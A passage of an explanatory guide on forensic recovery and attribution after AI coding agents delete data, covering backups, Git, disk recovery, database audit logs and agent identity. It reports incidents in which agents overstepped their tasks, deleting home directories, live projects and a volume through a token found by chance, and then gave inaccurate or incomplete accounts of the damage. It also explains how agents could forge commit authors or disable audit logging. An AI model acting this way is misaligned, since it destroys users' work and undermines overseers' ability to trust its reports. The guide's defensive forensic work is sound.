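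An investigator therefore has to find out which route a deletion took, as well as what it removed. The type of command matters too. In May 2026 a Railway customer accidentally replaced a PostgreSQL volume and asked for help in a thread called *Production Data Loss*. The customer was told that a deleted volume could be restored for 48 hours through an emailed link, but that a wiped volume could not be recovered.

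Soft deletion of a volume also doesn't protect the rows inside it. Another Railway customer destroyed all the tables in a production database with DROP SCHEMA CASCADE. The dashboard had no backups, so the customer cited the PocketOS case and asked Railway to check its disaster backups. According to the accepted answer in the thread (docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*), those safeguards cover the loss of a volume, but here the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command. The customer accepted this but said Railway's post about PocketOS had given the impression of wider protection.

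If Railway regularly copies every volume offsite, a copy from before the command should have contained the tables. Either the copies are less regular than the phrase "disaster backups" suggests, or Railway doesn't use them to recover deleted tables. A customer can't tell which, so it would be unwise to treat the copies as a backup.

The waiting period can also be too short. If Crane's volume had been soft-deleted on Friday afternoon with a 48-hour waiting period, that period would have ended on Sunday afternoon, around when Railway actually recovered the data. He would have needed to know about the undo button, or reach someone who did, by then.

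### Immutable copies

A soft delete may not help if the agent's credentials also allow it to empty the bin. An immutable copy is locked against changes and deletion until a set date. On Amazon's storage service, S3, the strictest form of this lock applies even to the account owner. A weaker form lets users with special permission remove it, so it protects against an agent only if the agent lacks that permission.

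ZFS has a simpler mechanism called a hold, which prevents anyone from deleting a snapshot until someone releases the hold. An administrator with enough privileges can release it, but the usual scheduled clean-up can't delete a held snapshot. After an accident, holds are worth placing on the last snapshots before the damage and the first ones after it, since many servers delete old snapshots automatically.

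After his accident, Grigorev added backups outside Terraform's control, so that a future `terraform destroy` would not delete them. He also turned on deletion protection for the database and versioning in S3, which keeps earlier versions of a deleted file. He points out that someone can still switch off deletion protection with a command, so it mainly prevents accidents.

A lock inside an account doesn't help if the provider closes or blocks the account. Only a copy with a different provider covers that risk. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account on 20 May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS case, and took the company's service offline.

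### Restore tests

Locks and waiting periods preserve whatever is in a backup, including an empty database. Someone has to restore the backup and inspect it to know that it contains the data.

Grigorev now restores a backup automatically every night. At 2 a.m. AWS makes its usual backup. At about 3 a.m. a small program creates a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program runs a query that counts the rows in one table, `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM email`. If the query works, the program stops the new database, so that Grigorev pays only for its storage, and deletes the one from the night before. He always has a recent copy that he has restored at least once, and he can switch the platform to it if the main database fails.

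This would have exposed Railway's broken restore process on the first night. It would have exposed the empty dental database only if the program checked the count, because a count query on an empty table still succeeds and returns zero. A better test compares the count with the previous night's and checks that the newest row is from the previous day. It can also look up a few records that should never change.

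## Version control and the remains of deleted files

Programmers often don't separately back up the code on their own computers, because they rely on Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of a project's files. Git stores this history in a hidden folder called `.git` inside the project folder, so an agent that deletes the project folder usually deletes the history too. Otherwise the history is hard to destroy, because most Git commands that seem to erase saved work only remove the name used to find it.

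### How Git stores content

Git saves each version of a file as an object called a blob. To name the blob, Git puts the word "blob", the length of the contents and a zero byte in front of the contents, then runs the result through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short number that is practically unique to that data. Most Git repositories use SHA-1. In those repositories, a file containing only the word "hello" and a line break always has the name `ce013625030ba8dba906f756967f9e9ca394464a`. If an agent changes one letter, the hash changes, and Git stores the new version without overwriting the old one.

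To save a version of the whole project, a user or agent stages the changed files with `git add` and then makes a commit. The commit contains the hash of a list of all the project's files and their blobs, the hash of the previous commit, and an author, a date and a message. Git hashes all of this to name the commit, so changing any byte of any file in that version, or anything in the history before it, would produce a different name. If a colleague's email from last week includes a commit's hash and the repository still has an intact commit under that hash, the files in that commit have not changed since the email, whatever the agent has done.

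A branch is just a name that points to one commit. Moving or deleting the branch leaves the commit where it was.

### Finding commits that no branch leads to

Suppose the ferry company keeps its website in Git, and an agent runs `git reset --hard HEAD~3`. This moves the branch back by three commits and makes the files match the older version. The last three days of work disappear from the folder and from the ordinary history. But Git also keeps a reflog, a local list of the commits that each branch has pointed to, with another list for HEAD, the version currently checked out. The command `git reflog` would show something like this:

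```
4f1c2ab HEAD@{0}: reset: moving to HEAD~3
9d02e77 HEAD@{1}: commit: Add winter timetable
```

Running `git branch rescue 9d02e77` creates a branch that points to the lost commit. This recovers all three commits, since each one points to the commit before it.

If the agent deletes a branch, Git also deletes that branch's reflog. The reflog for HEAD still lists the branch's commits if someone had worked on it on that computer.

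A forced push replaces a branch on the shared server with the agent's version, even if that version lacks other people's commits. Colleagues who had already downloaded those commits still have them, even after fetching the new version. The server may have them too, but Git does not keep reflogs on servers by default, so the hosting company may have to search for them.

When the reflog doesn't help, `git fsck --lost-found` looks for objects that nothing else refers to. It can find uncommitted work, because `git add` immediately stores a file's contents as a blob. If the agent resets the project before the commit, the reset removes the file's name from the list of staged files but leaves the blob. The investigator gets a file named after its hash and has to open it to identify it. A user who staged the same file three times may find three versions, and the blobs don't record which is the latest.

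### How long unreachable work lasts

Git calls an object unreachable when no branch or other name leads to it, and eventually deletes it. Git's documentation gives three default periods:

| What Git keeps | Default period |
|---|---|
| Reflog entries for commits still in the branch's history | 90 days |
| Reflog entries for commits no longer in that history | 30 days |
| Unreachable objects | 2 weeks |

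As git-memo's *Garbage Collecting* explains, Git never deletes an unreachable commit while a reflog still lists it. The ferry company therefore has 30 days to recover the three commits. The two-week grace period does not usually extend this, because Git counts it from when it wrote the object, and the object is normally more than two weeks old by the time the reflog entries expire.

Staged work that was never committed has no reflog entry, so after a reset only Git's default two-week grace period protects it. That period starts when the file is staged. If an employee staged a file three weeks ago and the agent resets the project today, the next clean-up can delete the contents.

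These periods set the earliest time Git can delete an object, but it may do so much later. Git deletes old objects only during a clean-up called `git gc`. Some commands start this automatically once there are roughly 6,700 loose objects or more than 50 packs (files in which Git combines objects). A small project may not reach either number for years. Newer versions of Git gather unreachable objects into a "cruft pack" instead of leaving them as loose files, but the default period is still two weeks.

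An agent can also set Git's retention periods to zero by running `git reflog expire --expire=now --all` and then `git gc --prune=now`. The first command removes the reflog entries and the second removes the unreachable objects. An agent asked to make a repository smaller might well run both. After an accident, the owner should first copy the whole `.git` folder as ordinary files, because `git clone` leaves out the reflog and usually the unreachable objects.

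### What Git never held

Git can restore only what someone has added to it, so it has no copy of untracked files or unstaged edits. Projects also have a list of files for Git to ignore, typically including passwords, local databases and large data files, which may be the hardest files in the folder to replace.

| Command | Committed work | Staged work | Unstaged edits | Untracked files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
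| `git reset --hard` | Stored, perhaps unreachable | Stored without file names | Lost | Usually unaffected |
| `git branch -D` | Stored, perhaps unreachable | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| `git push --force` | Stored in other people's copies | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| `git clean -fd` | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Lost, except ignored files |
| Deleting the project folder | Lost, except in other copies | Lost | Lost | Lost |

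Most of the damage agents do with Git seems to be to uncommitted work. In *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, yurukusa counted three unconnected reports on Claude Code's issue tracker between 25 April and 8 May 2026, all from users who had lost uncommitted work to Git commands.

The harness may have copies of files that Git lacks. Claude Code logs the contents of files that it reads and writes during a session. *How I recovered code that Claude lost* describes how a user rebuilt most of the lost files completely from these logs. The user also recreated the lost Git history by replaying, in order, the Git commands logged in earlier sessions. This method works only for files that the agent read or wrote. Claude Code normally keeps the logs in the user's home directory, so deleting that directory also deletes the logs.

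Git can also make intact files look lost. In *Claude Code ate my repo*, a user found 876 files (181,122 lines) listed as untracked and only seven files left in the repository. The 876 files were still on disk and the history was intact, but the latest version of the project no longer included them. `git log` led to the commit responsible.

### Authors, dates and messages

A commit's hash covers its author, date and message as well as its files, so nobody can alter them afterwards without changing the hash. But Git doesn't check whether they were true when someone wrote them. An agent could run this command:

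```
GIT_AUTHOR_DATE="2026-11-02T09:00" git commit \
  --author="Maria Lund <maria@example.com>" -m "Fix typo"
```

A commit that deletes 400 files could still appear in Git's log as a typo fix made by Maria Lund on the morning of 2 November. An agent can misattribute a commit without intending to deceive, because by default it commits under whatever name the user has set. The commit's second date, which records when it was last rewritten, comes from the computer's clock but is just as easy to set, and the reflog takes its times from the same source.

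A commit message is the agent's own account of what it changed, so an investigator should use `git diff` to compare the commit with the one before it and see which files and lines changed. A hosting service's record of when it received the commit is better evidence of the date than anything inside the commit.

### What deleting a file does to the disk

Most folders outside software projects have no version control, and many have no snapshots either. Where both are missing, what remains after a deletion depends on the file system.

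On ext4, the usual file system on Linux, an ordinary file has three parts. The entry in its folder connects the name to a number. That number identifies an inode, a small record with the file's size, owner, times and the locations of its contents. The contents are in data blocks elsewhere on the disk. Deleting a file that has no other name and that no program has open affects each part differently:

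1. ext4 removes the entry from the folder. Recent versions of Linux also erase the old name.
2. It writes the time of deletion into the inode and clears the locations of the data blocks.
3. It marks the inode and the blocks as free, but doesn't touch the contents of the blocks.

The full text of a deleted report may still be on the disk, but nothing connects it to a name or lists which blocks belong to it.

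Windows normally uses NTFS, which has one record for each file in a table called the Master File Table. The record contains the file's name, its timestamps, and either the locations of its contents or, if the file is very small, the contents themselves. Deleting the file marks the record as free but leaves most of it in place, so recovery programs can often list deleted files by name until Windows reuses their records.

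### Journals and timestamps

Like a database, ext4 keeps a journal so that it can repair itself after a crash. By default, the journal stores complete copies of the blocks that hold the file system's own structures, such as folders and inodes, but not the contents of files. An older copy of an inode may still list the locations that the deletion cleared, and some ext4 recovery programs rely on these copies. The journal has a fixed size and ext4 keeps writing over it, so on a busy disk the copies may last only minutes or hours.

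NTFS has a similar log for repairs and a separate change journal, which backup and search programs use to find changed files. Each record in the change journal has the file's name, a number for its folder, the time and the type of change, such as a deletion, an overwrite or a renaming. It doesn't include the file's contents or identify the user or program that made the change. An administrator can print the journal with `fsutil usn readjournal C:`. The journal is the closest thing on an ordinary Windows computer to a list of what an agent deleted, though Windows drops the oldest records when it is full.

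Timestamps are weaker evidence because a file system keeps only the latest ones. A folder's modification time shows when an entry in it was last added, removed or renamed, and creating another file overwrites that time. A file that an agent moved keeps its old modification time, so a search for recently modified files will miss it. Programs can also set modification times to any value, and archive tools routinely set them when unpacking files.

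### Carving and TRIM

If the file system's structures are gone, a recovery program can search the raw disk for byte patterns that mark the start of known file types, a method called carving. JPEG photographs begin with the bytes FF D8 FF, so carving can find them fairly well. Plain text, including most source code, has no such marker. Carved files come back without names, folders or dates, and if a file's blocks were scattered over the disk, the program may join the wrong pieces.

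In *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, a thread on the Cursor editor's forum, a reply advises a user whose agent had deleted files on a Windows drive to stop using the disk immediately, because any new data can overwrite the deleted files' blocks. It adds that the chances of recovery are usually low on solid-state drives, because of TRIM, and much better on hard disks.

A hard disk can write new data directly over old data, but a solid-state drive must first erase a whole group of blocks. Erasing is slow, so the drive does it in advance when it can. The operating system uses the TRIM command to mark blocks that are no longer needed. Windows normally sends TRIM as soon as it deletes a file. Many Linux systems send it once a week, so an owner who shuts down the computer quickly may still be able to recover data deleted in the past few days.

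The Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru, India, lost about 15% of its archive on 19 July 2026, including the only photographs of some sites, according to The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a blog post based on the victim's report. Claude Code was supposed to clear a cache inside a Linux system running on a Windows computer. It put the command in the wrong kind of quotation marks, which left the name of the cache folder blank, so the command ran for four minutes and deleted everything it could reach, including files on the Windows drives. Two recovery programs could still list the names of the deleted files from the Master File Table, but the contents read as zeros.

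Many drives return zeros for a block as soon as they accept the TRIM command, and erase the memory cells later. The zeros therefore don't prove The CyberSec Guru's conclusion that the drive had physically erased the data within those four minutes. The result is the same for the owner, because ordinary software can read only what the drive returns. This also makes a recovery program's list of file names poor evidence that the files are recoverable, and opening a few of them is a much better test.

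Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes another loss on a drive with TRIM. Claude ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` to remove three project folders, but the last argument, `~/`, refers to the user's entire home directory. The deletion included the stored passwords that Claude Code needed to contact Anthropic's servers, so the agent could no longer explain what it had done.

### Gemini CLI: files moved to a folder that did not exist

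Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, asked Gemini CLI to move the files from his coding experiments into a new folder. The AI Incident Database dates this to 21 July 2025. According to Slashdot's summary of a Mashable article, Gupta couldn't find the new folder on his desktop, and after several failed searches the agent reported that the files were gone.

The agent wrote that the command to create the folder had probably failed silently and that its later moves had sent the files to "an unknown location". *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, a discussion that Gupta started on the forum Hacker News as anuraag2601, quotes this message. The agent added that security restrictions stopped it from searching outside the project folder.

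AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records that the moves overwrote all but one of the files, so the files had probably not gone to an unknown location. If a folder called *new* doesn't exist, the command `move a.txt new` renames the file *a.txt* to *new*. Running `move b.txt new` then renames *b.txt* to *new* as well, replacing the first file. After ten such moves, there is one file called *new*, with the contents of the last file moved.

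This explanation depends on which command the agent used, because some versions do not replace an existing file, or do so only after confirmation. Gupta posted what he described as the full transcript of the session, which should show the commands. The NTFS change journal could have confirmed their effect, since it would record one rename per file, all to the same name.

Attempts to reverse the moves reportedly failed, and the agent called the failure irreversible without a good basis. When one file replaces another in this way, NTFS frees the old file's space without overwriting it, so a recovery program might have found the contents on a hard disk, at least for a while. Someone who believed the agent would instead have searched the disk for a misplaced folder and kept using the computer, which makes recovery less likely.

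Everything known about this case comes from Gupta, including the agent's messages. Google had not answered Mashable's request for comment when the article appeared.

### Claude Opus 5: a deleted home directory

In August 2026, a Reddit user reported that Claude Opus 5 had deleted their home directory after they asked it for a backup. The Tom's Hardware article *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* gives the command as `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"`. The agent was using a Unix-style command line on Windows, where `/c/Users/` is another way of writing `C:\Users\`. It apparently mistook the unfamiliar path for a backup it had put in the wrong place, and deleted it.

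The agent's command named one user's folder, which normally contains that person's documents, desktop, downloads and settings, but not Windows itself or other users' files. The user therefore overstated the damage in writing that the agent had wiped the "entire drive". Some files in the folder probably survived too, because Windows usually blocks the deletion of files that a program has open. The agent's message, "Sorry, typo," was also inaccurate, because it suggests a slip in typing, when the agent had misidentified the folder.

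It is unclear whether the user recovered anything. The `rm` command bypasses the Windows Recycle Bin, so the user would have needed a backup or a recovery program. The user's post is the only source for this case, and nobody seems to have published a listing of the disk from before or after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* covers a different case that is easy to confuse with this one, but it involved the older model Claude Opus 4.8.

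### Claude Code: 48,000 files in 103 seconds

The developer in this case, from September 2026, was using Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical stock option prices. The agent had finished ten of eleven repair jobs without trouble. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project for testing changes. According to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, the developer had told the agent to change only the copy.

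*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. The existing script couldn't update the mirror, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The agent's script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted the live project they led to.

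After the script had finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something (Fadilpašić, 2026, *I broke something*). Unlike Replit's agent, this one reported the damage unprompted, and its brief message was accurate but incomplete.

The script logged 55,550 deleted files. The agent was supposed to delete 7,332 of them, which belonged to the old mirror, and the developer attributes the other 48,218 to the live project. The log is better evidence than an agent's closing message because the script wrote it during the deletion. But the agent wrote the script, so a mistake in the script could affect the log too.

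The Windows change journal could have provided an independent count of the deletions. A deletion record for a file with a 20-character name takes about 100 bytes, so 55,550 deletions would need about 6 MB. The journal is typically 32 MB, so it should have held all of them until later activity displaced them. The folder number in each record would also have distinguished the mirror's files from the project's.

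The deletions also reached the project's `.git` folder. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the file history was unrecoverable. The Ukrainian site Internetua's retelling of the TechRadar article adds that Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. A list of files in Git therefore does not prove that Git can restore them. `git fsck` checks whether the objects that store file contents are present.

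The index could still have been useful. It is Git's list of tracked and staged files, and it stores the hash of each file's contents. If a recovery program had found nameless files on the disk, the developer could have calculated their hashes with `git hash-object` and looked them up in the index. A match would have given the file its name back and proved that it was complete. (On Windows, Git often changes line breaks before it calculates a hash, so the comparison has to do the same.)

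The developer admitted having no current copy in a remote repository. Reddit users suggested recovery programs and Windows shadow copies, a form of snapshot, but it is unclear whether either recovered any data. The figures, the log and the agent's message all come from the developer's post, which has since disappeared from Reddit. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the extent of the loss.

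### The law professor's notes

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, his autumn syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law were gone. Claude wrote that it had deleted the files through carelessness, and Tom's Hardware quotes that message in its headline.

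A request to renumber pages led to a deletion, and carelessness doesn't explain how. Neither the model nor the program it used to access Baude's files is public, as Cross notes, so the cause could have been a misread instruction, a fault in the program or overly broad permissions. No published record of the disk shows which command ran.

Baude recovered all his files from the version history in Dropbox, an online storage service that synchronises a folder between computers. Dropbox copies deletions, as a replica does, but it also keeps deleted files and earlier versions for a limited time, usually 30 days on personal plans.

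Baude's public account is the source for the deletion and the recovery. It is somewhat better evidence than the anonymous Reddit posts, because he is a named academic who had little to gain by exaggerating and he reported that the files came back. Dropbox's history would normally show when each file disappeared and from which account, so an investigator could check the time and extent of the deletion without relying on the agent's apology.

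## Tying a change to the agent that made it

The ferry company's log and recovered copies prove that transaction 8841 deleted 1,800 bookings and altered 240 more, but not that an agent ran it. The booking website, an hourly clean-up job, an employee and a second agent may all have been connected to the database at 14:03, perhaps with the same username and password. An agent's admission would be weak evidence, like the confession Lemkin obtained. The company needs to identify the source because the clean-up job, if it was at fault, will run again in an hour.

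flashdba's *The Audit Trail Was Your Ground Truth. It Isn’t Anymore* (2026) describes a case of this kind. A regulator asks who decided to change a customer's credit limit. The database's log shows three updates in one transaction at 14:23:07, made by a service account, which is a login meant for programs. An agent had inherited that login, so the log was complete but didn't identify the agent.

### From the tool call to the row

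The model asks for a command in a tool call, and the harness runs the command as a process on some computer. The process opens a network connection to the database, which starts a session under a login. The session runs a transaction, and the write-ahead log records what that transaction did to each row. To tie the row to the agent, an investigator has to connect records from several places:

| Link | Record | How it often breaks |
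|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The harness's session log | The log omits the command's text |
| Process and connection | Process and network logs | Nobody turned them on |
| Database session and login | The database's connection log | Several programs share a login or a connection |
| Transaction number | Statement log or audit log | Logging is off, or omits the number |
| Log record and changed row | Write-ahead log | The server has recycled the file |

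A harness log that shows only "database tool called" is of little use for tying a change to an agent. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe such an action as covered but not recoverable. They also show that if every relevant record lacks a field needed to answer a question, logging more events of the same kind won't help. For attribution, the missing field is usually an identifier that two neighbouring records should share.

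Shell history usually omits an agent's commands, because shells such as bash normally save only what someone types in an interactive session, and a harness usually starts a new, non-interactive shell for each command. Linux can instead log every program that starts, along with its parent process, but an administrator has to set this up beforehand. Even then, if an agent writes a script that a scheduler runs later, the log lists the scheduler, not the agent, as the script's parent.

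### Statement logs and pgAudit

By default, PostgreSQL logs neither successful connections nor the text of successful statements, and each log line begins with only a time and a process ID. Setting `log_statement` to `mod` makes it log insertions, updates, deletions, truncations and changes to the structure of the database. An administrator can also add the login, the client's address and port, the transaction number and a session identifier to the start of each line. The session identifier combines the process ID with the time the process started, so it can distinguish sessions when the operating system reuses a process ID.

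An ordinary statement log records what the client requested, which may differ from what the database did. If an agent's script assembles a table's name from two pieces of text, searching the log for that name will find nothing. pgAudit, a PostgreSQL extension, logs the table's full name and can include the number of affected rows. But it logs nothing until someone configures it, and the administrator has to use a separate setting to include the login on each line. Its table-by-table mode also omits TRUNCATE, which deletes every row in a table.

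pgAudit's documentation warns that it can't reliably audit superusers, the administrators of the database, who can change its settings. An agent with a superuser login could therefore turn the audit off before deleting anything. On its hosted databases, Google Cloud puts pgAudit's entries in the customer's cloud audit logs. According to Google Cloud's *Audit for PostgreSQL using pgAudit*, an entry includes the user, the database session and the statement. A database login alone wouldn't normally let an agent delete entries there.

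Connection pools can break the link between a session and a client even when all this logging is on. A pool keeps a few database connections open and lends them to programs, often for one transaction at a time. One database session may then contain a customer's booking, a scheduled job's deletion and an agent's update, all appearing to come from the pool's address. To tell them apart, investigators need the pool's log or an identifier that each client sends with its statements.

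### Railway's token

Outside the database, an API token can hide who acted, just as a shared login can. Abdelwahab writes that when PocketOS's agent used the token it had found, Railway's API honored the deletion request "the same way it would for a CLI command or a CI pipeline". A person types a CLI command in a terminal, while a CI pipeline runs automatic jobs that test and publish code.

A token of this kind works for whoever presents it. The request carried a valid, long-lived token with access to everything in the account, but no proof of who was using it. The agent sent the request with curl, which people and automated jobs also use. A network address could have narrowed the source to one machine, but it could not have shown whether the agent or its user sent the request. The claim that the agent sent it therefore depends on the record of the agent's session.

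Railway also offers tokens limited to one project or one environment. If PocketOS had made one for the agent alone, that token would have limited the damage and made the request much easier to trace to the agent.

### Two commits within one second

Suppose the ferry company's clean-up job and its agent run on the same office server and both log in as `ferry_app`. The job deletes expired seat reservations from the *holds* table. The agent says it only cleared expired holds and that the job must have deleted the bookings.

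The write-ahead log shows two transactions that committed at 14:03:07. Transaction 8840 deleted rows from *holds*, and 8841 damaged *bookings*. With statement logging on and a longer prefix, the server log might also contain these lines, shown here in simplified form:

```
Time          Process  Client           Transaction  Statement
14:03:06.981  5120     10.0.0.8(41822)  0            DELETE FROM holds ...
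14:03:07.020  5127     10.0.0.8(41830)  0            DELETE FROM bookings ...
14:03:07.310  5127     10.0.0.8(41830)  8841         UPDATE bookings ...
```

The number in parentheses is the client's port, which distinguishes two connections from the same machine. Both DELETE lines show transaction 0 because PostgreSQL logs a statement before running it and assigns a transaction its number only when it first changes something. The transaction had its number by the time of the UPDATE, so the UPDATE line ties transaction 8841 to process 5127. If the agent had sent only a single DELETE, the investigator would have had to match it to 8841 by time and table.

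The server log still doesn't show which of the two sessions was the agent's. A record from the office server showing which process used port 41830 would distinguish them. If the harness started that process, and the harness's log contains the same DELETE, then the agent ran transaction 8841 and its account is wrong.

Without a record of the port, the text of the command may be enough to identify the agent. The DELETE on *bookings* appears in the harness's log and nowhere in the clean-up job's code, so the job probably didn't send it. This reasoning fails if two agents sent the same command, or if the agent ran a program that generated its own SQL, as Claude Opus 5 did with Prisma.

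The company could have avoided most of this work by giving the agent its own login. It could also have had the harness put the agent's session number in `application_name`, a label that PostgreSQL can print on each log line. But the client chooses this label, so it can be false, like a Git author field.

### Clocks that disagree

In the example, the harness timestamps events using the office server's clock, and the statement log uses the database server's clock. If the two clocks differ by half a second, an investigator who matches events by time could pair the agent's tool call with the clean-up job's session.

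An investigator can use queries that appear in both logs to estimate the difference between the harness's clock and the database's. Suppose the harness sent a query at 14:02:40.0 and got the result at 14:02:40.3, while the database logged the query at 14:02:43.1. The database must have received it between those two harness times, so its clock was 2.8 to 3.1 seconds ahead. A second query that gave a range of 2.1 to 3.0 seconds would narrow this to between 2.8 and 3.0. If the ranges don't overlap, either the investigator has matched the wrong queries or the difference between the clocks changed from one query to the next.

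Matching log entries by shared identifiers is safer than matching them by time. The order of entries can also mislead, and AWS warns that entries in its CloudTrail audit log are not in any specific order. Tracing a change is harder when a task passes through several agents and companies. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, note that existing audit rules generally assume one application and one transaction, while someone investigating agents has to combine logs from different organisations, each with its own clocks.

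### Four grades of proof

It helps to state how far the evidence reaches, because a report that "the agent deleted the data" can rest on very different records.

| Grade | What the records establish | What may still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Change proven | The data changed, and the change took effect | Who or what made it |
| Login proven | A particular login or token made the change | Which of its users was responsible |
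| Session proven | A particular connection made the change | Which program or person was using the connection |
| Agent's command proven | A tool call by the agent led to that connection and that change | Why the agent made the call |

For the deleted Swedish television season, the published evidence supports only the first grade. In Grigorev's case, AWS confirmed that the request came from his account, which proves the login, and the rest of the evidence comes from his description of the agent's session. Masad's statement that Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's data amounts to the fourth grade, but outsiders can't check it without the platform's logs.

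A harness log alone does not reach the fourth grade, since the command may have failed or someone else may have deleted the rows first. The investigator needs evidence from both the harness and the database, and an identifier or process record that links them. Even when the evidence reaches the fourth grade, the investigator still needs the session's instructions to determine whether the user asked for the deletion.

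If only one agent can use a login, proving that the login made a change comes close to proving that the agent made it. Giving each agent its own login is therefore the simplest improvement for most companies.

### Separate identities for agents

Separate identities for agents are still uncommon. Cockroach Labs' *Why Your AI Agent Has an Identity Problem* (2026) asserts that most agents in use run under a shared service account, and recommends a short-lived identity for each agent. The company sells a database and has an interest in the subject, but its claim is consistent with a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible human across all their systems. Surapani and colleagues, who cite the survey, use the term "attribution gap" for calls that pass every identity check but can't be traced to a task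 that a human authorised.

In February 2026, NIST proposed a project on the problem. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) want access systems to distinguish agents from humans and logs to link each action to the agent's own identity, but they leave open how to make such logs tamper-proof. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that the proposal drew more than 600 formal responses. By November, NIST had published a summary of the comments and was still collecting more, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

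AWS marks some requests as coming from agents. It runs several servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that many agents use to call outside tools, and these servers pass agents' requests on to other AWS services. According to AWS, they add the mark `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` and the server's name to each request. A company can then let agents read files but not delete them, even when the agents use a developer's credentials. CloudTrail also records the MCP session and the tool call's exact parameters, so an investigator can match the call to the harness's log.

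The mark appears only if the request goes through one of those servers. Grigorev's agent deleted his database with Terraform, which normally contacts AWS directly, so the request would have had no mark. An investigator therefore can't assume an unmarked request came from a human.

### Linking tool calls to their effects

Other projects try to record the connection between a model's output and its effects automatically. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, a way to run small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel, to read the agent's decrypted messages to and from the model and watch its processes, files and network connections. It links an action to a model's reply if the process descends from the agent, the action follows within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, or a file name or command from the reply appears in the action. It slowed three programming tasks by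 an average of 2.9%, though the researchers ran each task only three times with the tool and three times without.

A time window misses delayed effects, such as when another program later uses a script the agent wrote. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead marks the agent's process, every process it starts, every file those processes write, and any other process that later reads one of those files. In the test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script then read it. The agent's application log did not record that read. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions reconstructed the whole chain in 30 out of 30 runs on each of two machines.

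All those runs used the same prepared scenario, so they are better evidence that the tool's results are repeatable than that it would catch most real cases. A mark also shows only a link to the agent. A backup program that read one of the agent's files would be marked even if the agent had no influence on what the program did next. Agent-Warden loses its marks when the computer restarts, and it doesn't yet follow network connections, so it can't trace a command into a database on another machine.

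*PROV-AGENT* (2025) links each tool run to the model calls that informed it, but programmers have to add recording code to their tools. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, finds that few agent log formats cover both tool calls and the resulting changes in outside systems. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format with a mandatory field for the agent's identity. Each record contains the hash of the previous one, as a Git commit does, which exposes later tampering but not entries that were false from the start.

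For an ordinary PostgreSQL database, a company can make the connection itself with a comment in each statement:

`/* agent_session=7f3a call=12 */ DELETE FROM bookings ...`

PostgreSQL ignores a SQL comment identifying the agent but includes it in the statement log, and the comment normally passes through a connection pool unchanged. The harness should add the comment, because an agent that writes its own could leave it out or copy an old one. This works only if the agent has no other way into the database. If an agent finds a password in a file and connects directly, as PocketOS's agent did with a token, its statements won't carry the comment.

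## Restoring data without losing evidence or later work

Restoring data to service can destroy the evidence needed to reconstruct what happened to it. That evidence includes the damaged database, its logs and the agent's session, which many restore procedures overwrite or discard.

Suppose the ferry company had noticed the missing bookings at 14:40 and immediately restored its live database to 14:02. The restore would have brought back the 1,800 deleted bookings and the original versions of the 240 altered ones. But it would also have erased the damaged table and everything customers had done since 14:02. Without that table or a usable log, the company couldn't have identified the 240 bookings the agent had altered, or warned passengers who had meanwhile seen a wrong sailing date.

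Lemkin's rollback may have destroyed evidence in the same way. If it worked as Soto describes, Replit replaced the emptied database with an earlier branch. The emptied database could have shown whether a command had dropped and recreated the tables or only deleted their rows, which would have narrowed down the cause.

### What a Replit restore replaces

According to Replit's documentation as of November 2026, rolling back to a checkpoint returns the app's files, its development database and the agent's memory to that point. This removes the deletion from the agent's memory, so the agent can't answer questions about it and may repeat it. The user should copy the conversation before rolling back. Rolling back does not change the production database, which has a separate restore process.

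After a point-in-time restore of the production database, the user can restore again only to an earlier moment. Someone who restores to 13:50 and then discovers that the damage began at 14:03 can't recover the data written in those thirteen minutes. It is therefore safer to export the live data, restore to the latest plausible time, and move backwards if the damage is still there.

Restoring one of Replit's daily backups destroys less evidence, because the company's support staff can still bring back the replaced data, but a daily backup can be almost a day old. A missing day in the list of backups isn't necessarily suspicious, because Replit skips the daily backup while a database is archived, which happens after 24 hours without access.

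Restoring the production database doesn't change the app's code, so new code may end up running on an old database. To bring both back to the same moment, Replit tells users to restore the database, roll back to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again. The rollback also resets the development database and the agent's memory, so a user who wants to repair only the live app can still lose evidence from the development side. Skipping the rollback is also risky because publishing applies structural changes from the development database to production, according to Replit's *Production Databases*, a page from mid-2026. If the agent had dropped a column in development, publishing without the rollback could remove the restored column again.

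Replit has changed these rules more than once:

| Date | Effect of a checkpoint rollback on the database |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Restored the app's only database together with its code |
| May 2026 | Left the database alone unless the user ticked "Database", which covered only the development database |
| November 2026 | Restores the development database together with the code |

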